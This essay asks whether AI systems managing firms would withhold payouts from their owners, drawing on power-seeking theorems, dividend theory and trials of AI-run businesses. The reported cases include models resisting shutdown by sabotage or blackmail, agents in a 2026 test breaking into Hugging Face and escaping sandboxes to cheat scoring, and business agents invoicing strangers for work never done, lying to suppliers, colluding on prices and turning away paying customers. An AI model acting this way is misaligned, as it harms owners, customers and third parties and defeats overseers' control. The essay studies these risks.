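*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s* now, and *V*(*s*) is the most reward an agent could collect from now on. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the current reward, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

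Suppose a manager can either pay all of a firm's cash to the owners and wind the firm up, or keep the cash. If it keeps the cash, it can then settle permanently on one of three plans: open more shops, run a laboratory or hold bonds. Give each of the four final states a random reward between 0 and 1. A wound-up firm stays wound up, so its power is the average of one random reward, which is 1/2. If the firm still has its cash, the manager can choose the best of the three plans, so the firm's power is the average of the highest of three random rewards, which is 3/4.

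Suppose the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Winding up gets the 4 in only six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, a patient manager should keep the cash.

The proof takes any goal that makes winding up the best choice and swaps its reward for winding up with its reward for opening shops, which makes keeping the cash the best choice. Every goal that favours winding up therefore has at least one rearranged version that favours keeping the cash, so the first kind can never outnumber the second.

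Turner and colleagues proved that whenever one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of a goal will favour the larger set as the smaller one. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), showed that in the original article's small example, at least three-quarters of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. The share may be much higher when an agent has more options. In the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

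The theorem applies to an agent that always knows which state it is in, acts optimally, and cares only about its average reward over an endless future. The two sets of outcomes must also be separate from the agent's other options. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks hide information and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They note that designers try to choose good goals, whereas the theorem counts every rearrangement of a goal equally. They conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a longer work that includes the theorem, covers trained systems in a separate chapter.

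An optimal agent sometimes does best by giving up power. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a position with a power of 3/4 and one with a power of 2/3. The less powerful position is better for two-thirds of goals, because going through the other would be a detour. A manager that already knows what it will do with the money gains nothing from options it will never use.

### From winding up to an ordinary dividend

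Most payouts are much less drastic than winding up a firm. A firm that pays a £1 million dividend this year can often earn the money back next year, and under the theory a patient manager has little reason to resist such a payout. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move between two states in one step each way, the states differ in power by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, that limit is 0.01, compared with the 0.25 reduction in power from winding up the firm in the example.

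So the mathematics gives much more reason to fear that AI managers would resist liquidation than that they would resist dividends. It might also apply to a payout that permanently ruled out a plan, such as one that used up the money for a site the firm would never have another chance to buy.

The model does leave out one reason a manager might resist even small dividends. It has a limited number of states, so there is a largest possible firm, and a patient manager can always get back to that size after paying one. A real firm may be far from any such limit. If it can reinvest at 8%, £1 million kept today becomes about £10 million in thirty years. Even if the firm pays out the £1 million and replaces it next year, it will be smaller than if it had kept both sums.

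### Is something useful always worth pursuing?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom conflates the claim that certain things would help with many goals with the claim that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire, which would be helpful but would take a lot of time and might not work. An agent that has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

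These are good objections to the idea that every AI system will set out to get rich, but they are less reassuring about an AI manager. In the bank and billionaire examples, the agent has to obtain the money, whereas a manager already has it. To keep it, the manager only has to recommend a smaller dividend, which is legal and takes no effort. The main risk is that the owners may object or replace the manager, so the costs Gallow describes protect owners only as far as they can make withholding risky for the manager.

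Gallow also tests the thesis formally, by imagining an agent that desires each possible outcome to a random degree, independently of the others. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. Over a series of choices, it leans towards acts that leave it more choices later, as in Turner and colleagues' model, but Gallow finds no similar tendency to gather resources.

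But the goals people give managers differ from random desires. An agent whose satisfaction with each outcome is independent of the others might love selling a million cars and hate selling a million and one. A manager told to raise sales will prefer almost any outcome with higher sales, and extra cash helps it reach most of those. Gallow accepts random desires mainly for the sake of argument, and acknowledges that an AI system trained for a task may well end up wanting to do it.

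Thorstad also objects that the result of counting goals depends on how one lists the states. In the example, winding up was a single state. Suppose instead that the manager of a wound-up firm could keep moving its old records between five storerooms, and that each storeroom counted as a separate state. Winding up would then be best in five-eighths of the arrangements. If the counting argument were sound, offering storerooms would let owners make most AI managers willing to close the firm. If a sensible manager would see that the storerooms are all alike, counting states tells us little about what it will do.

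This is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict how an AI system with an unknown goal will behave. It matters less to owners, because they choose the goal. They can ask whether more cash would help the firm reach it, and for goals like growth, market share or survival the answer is usually yes.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis against both critics. Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Paying a dividend may be such a case, since it uses cash but wins investors' goodwill, and which is worth more depends on the manager's plans. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Few managers have such a chance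 even within their own firms, but one whose owners had exchanged their votes for non-voting shares would come close.

Much of this debate is about catastrophe. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would pursue power until they had permanently disempowered humanity, which would require a very strong preference for power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise point out that a country can seek power without wanting to destroy all its rivals. But owners could lose money from a much milder preference. If a manager had a slight preference for keeping cash and acted on it every year, it might withhold a tenth of their income.

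### A manager whose goal is to pay

The argument is weak for a manager that aims to get cash to its owners, because that manager would count each payout as a success. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) accept in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that an agent which knows more than its principal causes no problem as long as their goals fully match. A manager that aims to obey its owners also has no reason to refuse an order to pay. But to know when to give that order, the owners would need honest advice about how much the firm can spare.

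Giving the manager some other goal and adding a rule about dividends is less effective. Suppose the owners tell it to maximise sales but to pay out half of each year's profit. The firm is about to make £10 million, so the manager would have to pay them £5 million. If it spends £4 million on advertising before the year ends, profit falls to £6 million and the payout to £3 million. The manager has followed the rule, but its sales goal still gives it a reason to keep money from the owners, and the advertising lets it do so. The advertising may even be worthwhile, so the owners would find it hard to object.

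*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override an AI system as an obstacle to whatever goal the system has. On that view, a manager whose goal is growth would prefer that shareholders had no votes, even in a year when it paid them in full. But a manager that aimed to carry out the owners' wishes would want them to keep their votes, because it could learn from the votes what they wanted.

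But training may not produce the intended goal. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple AI agent to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, the agent collected them and ignored the chests. An AI manager that learned to build up cash in order to pay dividends could similarly keep accumulating cash without paying it out.

Thorstad replies that such failures mostly involve very simple systems, while a modern language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. GPT-4o, for example, rejected the key strategy when Thorstad asked about it. But a system that gives the right answer in conversation may still act differently at work.

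### Agents that took more than they were given

In 2025, researchers reported several tests in which AI models resisted control. Hadfield and Koh mention that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off, and that Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Rauba and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models from several developers misbehaved in simulated settings when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals. These tests bear more on survival, the first item on Bostrom's list, than on gathering resources. The situations were also artificial, and a model may behave differently in an ordinary job.

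The events of July 2026 took place on real computers. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software, and it meant to keep the agents apart. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems and used computing capacity belonging to someone else's account.

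The agents seem to have done all this to pass the test. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for a way to make cheating count as success. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary of the same title that some agents joined to obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials. This is close to what Bostrom predicted. Passing a test is a modest goal with no obvious connection to power, yet the agents sought access they did not have because it might help them pass.

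METR also found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. This weakens Thorstad's argument, which relies on the sensible answers that models give in conversation.

Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit the instrumental argument, though. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this unless its task was already hopeless, as some of the agents believed theirs was. METR thinks the agents also had a general inclination to help their peers. So habits from training may explain part of what happened, along with reasoning about means and ends.

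It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the message board, but many may not have found it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. According to the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of the report posted on an internet forum, at least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

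The investigators could not question the internal model responsible for most of the activity, and they relied on AI systems to read most of the records. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from the report. Some readers on the forum argued that these terms kept the investigation from being truly independent. But the central findings embarrassed OpenAI, so the company's influence probably did not exaggerate them.

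The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more similar incidents across all the major AI companies. At Anthropic, for example, agents escaped from restricted test environments to cheat on tasks.

These incidents are strong evidence that some AI agents will exceed the access they were given when doing so helps with an assigned task. They are weaker evidence that an AI manager would withhold dividends. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were working on a hacking test, which may have prompted them to consider hacking, and they pursued their goal for days rather than years. A manager also needs no new access to keep cash it already controls, so safeguards that stop an agent from breaking into other systems would not make it pay dividends.

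### When the argument reaches payouts

The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead, so even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to survive. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that this reason lasts only until the coffee arrives, while an agent with broader goals may have reasons to survive and gather resources over much longer periods. An AI manager told to run a market stall until Christmas Eve has no use for the takings after that, so its goal gives it no reason to withhold them from the owner. One told to build the country's largest retailer over thirty years could use all of its takings to pursue that goal.

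The goal must also be open-ended. If the owners want ten new shops, the manager has no use for more money once the shops are open. But a goal that looks limited can become open-ended if the manager also tries to be as certain as possible of achieving it, like the machine that keeps counting its 32 paperclips. Owners can avoid this by saying how much certainty is enough.

Finally, the manager must treat a payout as a cost. It will if its goal is sales, size or survival, because each pound paid out leaves it less to work with. If its goal is to get cash to the owners, it can justify keeping a pound now only if it expects to pay them more later, though it might still put off paying for a very long time. Owners could also make payouts a cost by accident, for example by judging the manager only on the value of the firm. It would then count every dividend as a loss, even though the owners had received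 the cash.

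## When does reinvesting profits stop serving the owners?

A £1 million dividend moves £1 million from a firm to the people who already own it, so in the simplest case they have no reason to care whether the firm pays it. Miller and Modigliani (1961) turned this idea into a theorem in *Dividend Policy, Growth, and the Valuation of Shares*. Suppose a company worth £100 million has set aside £10 million in cash for a new factory. If it builds the factory and pays no dividend, the owners hold shares worth £100 million. If it instead pays them the £10 million and sells £10 million of new shares to fund the factory, the new shareholders own a tenth of the company, and the original owners have £90 million in shares and £10 million in cash. Chicago Booth's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* compares the pair's earlier theorem, about debt, to a pizza that stays the same size however it is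 sliced.

Miller and Modigliani's dividend theorem assumes no taxes, fair share prices and an investment plan that stays the same whatever the dividend. It also assumes that the firm pays out at least as much as it has left after investing, which excludes the case that matters most to an owner with a reluctant manager, where the firm simply keeps the money. Harry and Linda DeAngelo argued in *The irrelevance of the MM dividend irrelevance theorem* (2005) that once a firm can keep it, payouts matter in the same way that investments do. The usual rule in corporate finance is to accept projects with a positive net present value, meaning that their future cash, valued today, exceeds their cost. A manager could follow that rule perfectly and still leave the owners with nothing by never paying out what the projects earned.

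Magni (2008), in *Relevance or irrelevance of retention for dividend policy irrelevance*, replied that retaining money does no harm in itself. If a firm holds back £1 million, invests it at exactly the cost of capital and later pays out the proceeds, the later payment fully makes up for the one owners missed. Magni and the DeAngelos differ mainly over what "irrelevant" should mean. Magni accepts that managers may put retained money into projects that earn less than the cost of capital, and the DeAngelos accept that owners won't mind a delay if they eventually receive full value. DeAngelo and DeAngelo (2007), in *Payout Policy Pedagogy*, want teachers to start from "full payout" instead of irrelevance.

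### Thirty years at 7%

Suppose a firm has £100 million to spare, and its owners could earn 10% a year elsewhere at the same risk. If the manager reinvests the money at 10% for thirty years, it grows to about £1,745 million. That future sum is worth £100 million today, because the owners would have to invest that much elsewhere to match it, so they lose nothing by waiting.

If the reinvested money earns only 7%, it grows to about £761 million, which is worth about £44 million today. The owners have lost over half of what they had, even though the firm has grown more than sevenfold and nobody has taken anything.

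In general, if the money earns a return *r* for *n* years and the cost of capital is *k*, its value today is

£100 million × ((1 + *r*) / (1 + *k*))ⁿ.

| Years before the payout | Size of the fund at 7% | Worth today at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £107m | £97m |
| 10 | £197m | £76m |
| 30 | £761m | £44m |
| 60 | £5,795m | £19m |

Each year of delay costs the owners about 2.7% of the value they had left. No single annual report would look alarming, because each would show a profit and 7% growth in the fund.

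The size of the loss depends on the cost of capital, which nobody can observe directly and which is lower for safe projects. If it is 8% for this firm, the owners have lost about a quarter of their money, and if it is 7%, they have lost nothing. A manager who wants to keep the cash therefore has a reason to argue that the firm's projects are safe.

Tax can justify retaining some profits. An owner who pays tax every year on investments outside the firm might earn 10% but keep 8% after tax, and would then do better to leave the money in a firm that earned 9%. But DeAngelo and colleagues conclude in their review that the benefits of deferring tax have at best a minor influence on what firms pay out.

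### Selling shares instead of waiting

An owner who wants cash from a firm that pays no dividends can sell a few shares each year, which economists call a homemade dividend. This works well if the firm earns its cost of capital. For example, if a £100 million stake grows to £110 million in a year, the owner can sell £10 million and still have £100 million.

Selling shares works much less well for owners of the firm that earns 7% and will pay nothing for thirty years. A buyer who knows the plan will offer £44 million for the whole firm on the first day, so an owner who sells at once loses as much as one who waits. *MM, Coase, and Corporate Finance* (DeAngelo and Karpoff, 2026) explains that a policy of paying out less than full value lowers the share price, which limits what owners can raise by selling their shares or borrowing against them. An owner can avoid the loss by selling before other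 investors understand the policy, but then the buyer bears it.

Buyers may also pay for control. Someone who could buy every share for £60 million and order the firm to hand over its £100 million would make £40 million, so the prospect of such a bid should keep the price above £44 million. Buying shares without votes doesn't give this control. A share that can never bring its holder a payout or control is worth nothing, however large the firm becomes, except to someone who hopes to sell it to a less informed buyer.

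Shares can be valuable even if the company has paid its owners nothing for years. Amazon pays no dividend and has not bought back shares since 2022, according to the Chinese news report *回购金额骤降83%！微软、谷歌、亚马逊、Meta、甲骨文曝出大消息* (东方财富网, 2026), yet it is among the most valuable companies in the world. Investors presumably expect it to pay them a great deal one day.

### Four instructions

Owners could give an AI manager several instructions that all sound like good stewardship. The table applies four of them to the same £100 million, assuming again that the owners can earn 10% elsewhere.

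| Instruction | If reinvested money earns 7% | If reinvested money earns 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Make the firm as large as possible | No payout, ever | No payout, ever |
| Maximise the firm's value in 30 years | Nothing for 30 years; the firm then has £761m | Nothing for 30 years; the firm then has £2,996m |
| Maximise payouts, discounted at 10% a year | £100m now | Always better to wait |
| Provide for owners who will live another 25 years | £100m now, for them to invest elsewhere | £12.75m a year for 25 years |

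A manager that pursues only size will reinvest profits whatever the return, even at 1%. A manager told to maximise the firm's value in thirty years will choose projects more carefully, because a bad one lowers the final figure, but it will still count every dividend as a loss. Adding past dividends to the final figure at face value wouldn't help much, since £100 million paid today would count as £100 million, while the same sum kept in the firm would count as £761 million. The owners would have to credit each dividend with 10% a year from the day they received it, and also tell the manager to pay them when the thirty years were up.

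The third instruction is the closest to standard finance theory, and at 7% it gives the owners what they should want. It fails if reinvested money always earns more than the discount rate. At 12%, a payout one year from now is worth £101.8 million today, one in thirty years £172 million, and one in a hundred years about £606 million. Waiting another year always adds 1.8% to the payout's present value, so there is no best date, and a manager that always takes the better option never pays out. The owners then receive nothing, the worst possible result, even though the manager followed its instruction every year.

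Magni's model avoids this problem because the firm has a liquidation date, when it pays out whatever is left. Magni describes this assumption as harmless and more realistic than assuming the firm lasts forever. But if the manager has found a reliable 12% return, only the liquidation date ensures that the owners get paid.

Returns can't stay that high indefinitely. Even if Britain's annual output, now about £3 trillion, grew by 4% a year, £100 million growing at 12% would overtake it in about 140 years. The firm would probably run out of good projects well before then, but the owners would already have died without receiving the payout. The manager could also keep postponing the payout without finding 12% returns. If it were as optimistic as Malmendier and Tate's overconfident executives, it could earn 7% every year and still wait because it expected 12% the next year.

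Only the fourth instruction makes the manager pay the owners during their lives whichever rate of return applies. At 12%, annual payments of £12.75 million use up the fund in 25 years, which suits owners who want to spend it all. Others may want to leave something to their children, and a firm with thousands of shareholders will have both 30-year-old and 80-year-old owners. The manager would have to know a lot about them and decide whose needs came first.

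Economists usually avoid that difficulty by assuming that owners can sell their shares at a fair price. The manager can then maximise the firm's value, and each owner can sell when it suits them. DeAngelo and Karpoff point out that this assumption fails when some investors know more than others, because owners can no longer count on a fair price and each wants policies that fit their own circumstances. A founding family may also be unwilling to sell because it would lose control. DeAngelo and colleagues note that ageing founders and several generations of heirs can want quite different things from the firm.

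Human boards have often used something vaguer than any of these four. DeAngelo and colleagues quote a 1935 interview in which Alfred Sloan, the chairman of General Motors, promised shareholders the largest share of earnings "consistent with the needs of the business". Sloan thought a company could even pay out more than it earned in a year, for example when lower sales freed cash it had needed for daily operations. But the directors decided what the business needed, so an AI manager could sincerely follow Sloan's rule and still pay shareholders nothing if it could always think of another need.

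### The Thellusson will

Peter Thellusson, a Genevan banker who settled in London, died in 1797 owning land that brought in about £5,000 a year and other property worth over £600,000. In his will, he instructed his trustees to accumulate the income until all the children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren alive at his death had died. The trustees would then divide the fund among his remaining descendants, so by design no descendant alive when he died could share in it.

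One estimate put the eventual fund at over £14 million, an enormous sum at the time. To grow that large, the fund would have needed a return of a little over 5% a year for about six decades. The family challenged the will, but the courts upheld it. Parliament passed a law in 1800 to stop other people from tying up their fortunes for so long.

The accumulation ended in 1856, and a further lawsuit over who the heirs were lasted until 1859. Expenses had been so heavy that the heirs received little more than Thellusson had left. If they received exactly the original sum, and 5% is a fair discount rate, it was worth about a twentieth of what it would have been worth to receive it in 1797.

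The £14 million was calculated correctly, but without the cost of running and defending the fund. A fund that should earn 5% a year ends where it began only if costs and poor returns cancel out that growth, which on £600,000 is about £30,000 a year. That may not have seemed outrageous in any one year. An AI manager might well cost less than sixty years of trustees and lawyers, but its computing bills would also reduce what a fund accumulated over a long period.

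Thellusson's trustees were also doing what the owner had asked, so the delay itself was not a failure on their part. The people who might have preferred the income had no right to change his instructions. Shareholders with votes can change their instructions, but they first have to notice that waiting no longer serves them.

### Data centres in 2025 and 2026

Even professional investors can find it difficult to notice when reinvestment stops serving the owners, as recent spending by large technology companies shows. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports figures for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, whose capital spending now goes mostly on data centres for AI.

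| First nine months of the year, five companies together | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash left after capital spending | $143.5bn | −$14bn |
| Share buybacks | $81.8bn | $13.6bn |
| Dividends | $33.9bn | $37.0bn |
| Payouts as a share of cash from operations | 27.4% | 9.3% |

The companies' operations brought in a record $542.9 billion in those months of 2026, but they spent $556.9 billion on capital projects. Their payouts fell by more than half and, as a share of operating cash, were the lowest in at least 15 years. The remaining payouts in effect came from reserves, borrowing or selling new shares.

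Companies in general still pay their owners. Investment Week's *Global share buybacks jump 26.8% to $572bn as technology overtakes financials* (2026) reports that global buybacks rose in the second quarter of 2026, and that technology companies were the largest source. The five companies have cut back because they think they have a better use for the money.

Published figures for "free cash flow" don't show whether they are right. Accountants subtract all capital spending, so they report a deficit of $14 billion whether or not the data centres are good investments. Jensen subtracted only spending on projects that earn their cost of capital. By his definition, if the data centres will earn theirs, the five companies had no free cash flow and were right to pay out little. If none of them will, the companies had over $500 billion of free cash flow and spent all of it.

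There is good evidence of demand. Revenue at Google's cloud business, which rents out computing power, was 103% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the companies' results, reports growth of 48% for Microsoft's cloud business and 39% for Amazon's. Microsoft also has $677 billion of contracted revenue yet to come. As 王 explains, a company pays for a data centre at the start and recovers the cost over many years, so even a sound investment would produce a period of negative cash flow.

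But fast-growing revenue doesn't show that the spending will pay for itself. That depends largely on how long the equipment lasts before better chips make it obsolete. A data centre that costs $100 million might bring in $26 million a year after running costs. At a 10% cost of capital, that income is worth $113 million today if the equipment lasts six years, but only $82 million if it lasts four. If the company spreads the cost evenly over six years in its accounts, it will report a profit of about $9 million a year for the first four years in either case.

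The evidence from share prices is mixed. Meta's shares fell 7% after it reported its results in October and raised the lower end of its spending forecast, though its revenue and adjusted earnings beat expectations. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, took this as a sign that investors were growing wary. Alphabet's shares lost 12.6% in a week, but its advertising revenue had also disappointed, it had paid a large European fine, and it had lost money on investments in other companies, so investors' doubts about data centres cannot explain the whole fall. Investors welcomed Microsoft's results, which showed lower spending than planned, but 王 attributes the lower spending to late deliveries by suppliers. *Die Schwäche der AI-Aktien wird zur Stärke der Mag 7* (2026), a German article, reported that shares in Meta, Amazon and Alphabet were rising strongly again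 by 9 November, and argued that scepticism about AI could relieve the pressure on these companies to invest.

The companies did not obviously change course in response. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) totals the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $640 billion in January and $720–740 billion in October.

Jensen's oil companies could pay for their own drilling, while several of these companies now have to raise money from outsiders. Amazon issued $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, and Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt. That exposes their plans to more scrutiny, which is some evidence against empire building. But lenders only need to believe they will be repaid with interest, and if a company's advertising business is profitable enough, lenders can be confident of that even if they expect its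 data centres to lose money for shareholders. Buyers of new shares have more reason to examine the plans, but they may have no power over them. According to Phillips, Meta is creating a class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening founder Mark Zuckerberg's control.

王 reports that the credit-rating agency S&P expects the cash flow of the five companies and SpaceX to recover only by 2029. Until then, an outsider will struggle to tell a good investment from one that is slightly too large. If the capital spending of those nine months proves to be worth 10% less than it cost, the owners of the five companies will have lost about $56 billion, more than the $50.6 billion they received in dividends and buybacks over the same period.

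## What have AI agents done when put in charge of a business?

Since 2025, several companies have put AI agents in charge of small businesses to see how well the agents would run them. Most of the businesses lost money, so there was little profit for an owner to collect. But the trials show how agents spend an owner's money under different instructions, and who is harmed when the agents behave badly.

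### Told to make money

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a trial in which seven AI models each had 72 hours to start a business and make it profitable. Each model had a computer, an email address and $300 in a bank account, and the instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

No customer paid the agents anything. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's software. When email services began blocking its messages, it switched to sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, because Stripe emails each invoice to the recipient. It billed strangers $12,350 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 sent another $81 of invoices, also to reach people through Stripe's emails. It also advertised a CV-writing service to job seekers whose addresses it had collected from a public forum. One of them complained of getting about three emails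 a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled all the invoices.

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents and owns several AI-run shops, set stricter rules for a trial that began on 30 November. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real businesses, five for each of three models. Each business had $1,000 and 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The agents could not approach strangers uninvited, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to give refunds easily.

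| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, says Astra's conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data.

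This is mildly encouraging for owners, because Astra saw no good prospects and left about nine-tenths of the money unspent, whereas the oil executives Jensen described kept drilling after they had run out of good wells. But few investments pay back within 77 hours, so the contest favoured any agent that spent little. An owner whose business has no prospects would also want the remaining $911 back, and the rules Faisal lists do not cover returning it.

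### Told to grow

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier trial with a different instruction: "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, had $350 and 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app with 61 users.

The agent struggled to advertise because websites blocked it as a bot and its logins to advertising services failed. To raise the number of users, it then spent $99.50 on a service that supplies people to test apps, and it set up the campaign so that the testers had an incentive to buy the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the app's price six times, and just before the deadline it made the app free to attract more installations. The app finished with 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, most of which was presumably the cost of running the model, since the agent's cash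 fell by only $99.50.

GPT 5.6 Sol also took part in the seven-model trial. When told to make money, it offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours, a service it could charge for, whereas it gave the product away when told to grow. The comparison is rough because the two trials had different businesses and time limits, but the difference is what one would expect from an agent following its instructions.

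Skyfall AI has also asked its system for growth. In July 2026 the company planned to buy a small online business and double its revenue within six months, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). By November its system, Steve-001, was running three businesses Skyfall had bought. Stanciuc reports that one had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase. The third had joined only a week earlier. Skyfall AI's press release says the second business's revenue had been falling for five years and had stabilised.

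These figures come from Skyfall, which has an interest in showing that Steve works. Skyfall's release gives revenue but not profit, and a firm can double its revenue by spending more on advertising than the new customers are worth. Skyfall reports the first business's growth over a quarter but says only that Steve had been in charge for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over.

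The human owner sets Steve's goals, permissions and spending limits. Steve checks each action it proposes against the owner's rules, then carries it out (with or without notifying the owner), waits for approval, or drops it. An owner might let it issue refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones. Such rules can stop Steve from spending money, but they don't make it pay the owner any. An owner who wanted a dividend would have to make paying one a goal, or take the money from the bank account directly.

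An AI system can also set growth targets for another AI system. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a shop in Anthropic's office. An agent called Claudius chose the stock and set the prices. For the second phase they added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, with a tool for setting Claudius's targets. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) quotes a memo from Cash that ends "Build the empire" and sets a quarterly revenue target of $15,000.

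Cash may only have been imitating the way human executives write. The shop expanded to New York and London because Anthropic's staff there wanted machines and Anthropic had Claudius open them. People also asked for growth in the other two cases. These trials therefore give little evidence that agents have their own desire to make a business larger, though an owner who asks for growth without mentioning payouts may get growth without payouts.

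### Money that went to customers

In the first phase of the project, Anthropic told Claudius that it owned the shop and had to make a profit, so it had no separate owner to pay returns to. Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for much less than it had paid.

Better tools and fixed procedures largely eliminated loss-making weeks in the second phase. The agent Cash helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It also approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the agents' training to be helpful caused this, because they made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice."

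Claudius was also careless about who was in charge. A member of staff claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted to call the chief executive "Big Dawg", a name that a colleague called Mihir had suggested. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to take back control. In the same way, an agent that does not want power could give its owner's power to somebody who does.

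Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the seven real vending machines it covers made a meaningful profit, and that the agents put pleasing customers ahead of the owner's profit. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, an agent repeatedly set its prices to zero, according to AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says the newspaper's reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

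The agents gained nothing from this, so there was no agency rent, but the owners still lost the money. When an agent habitually gives away refunds and discounts, the loss also fits the broad definition of capture. Customers received what should have gone to the owner, much as the steward's friend did when he rented a farm too cheaply.

Andon Labs' newer shops have lost money mostly through poor decisions. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent running on Google's Gemini $21,000 and told it to run a profitable café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of the budget. Some of that was the normal cost of opening a café, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon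 Labs employee thought the agent had forgotten its earlier orders, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

Another agent, Luna, received $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco, according to the podcast *World's first AI store manager*. In September 2026 a visitor found no customers there, and the shop was losing money fast. Luna eventually recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, notes that the experiment highlights how agents struggle to act without a direct prompt. If so, an agent might leave cash in the bank for years because nobody had asked for it.

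### Lies that would have saved the owner money

More recent agents have been much harder on the people they deal with, at least in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent must pay $2 a day for the machine and bargain with suppliers by email, and some of the suppliers try to cheat it.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models made money and lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price, saving the business 35 cents a can. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes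 of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers, and it refused most customers' refund requests.

How often agents collude or lie varies a good deal between models. In contests between several agents, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and still earned more than any other model, with an average final balance of $15,515.

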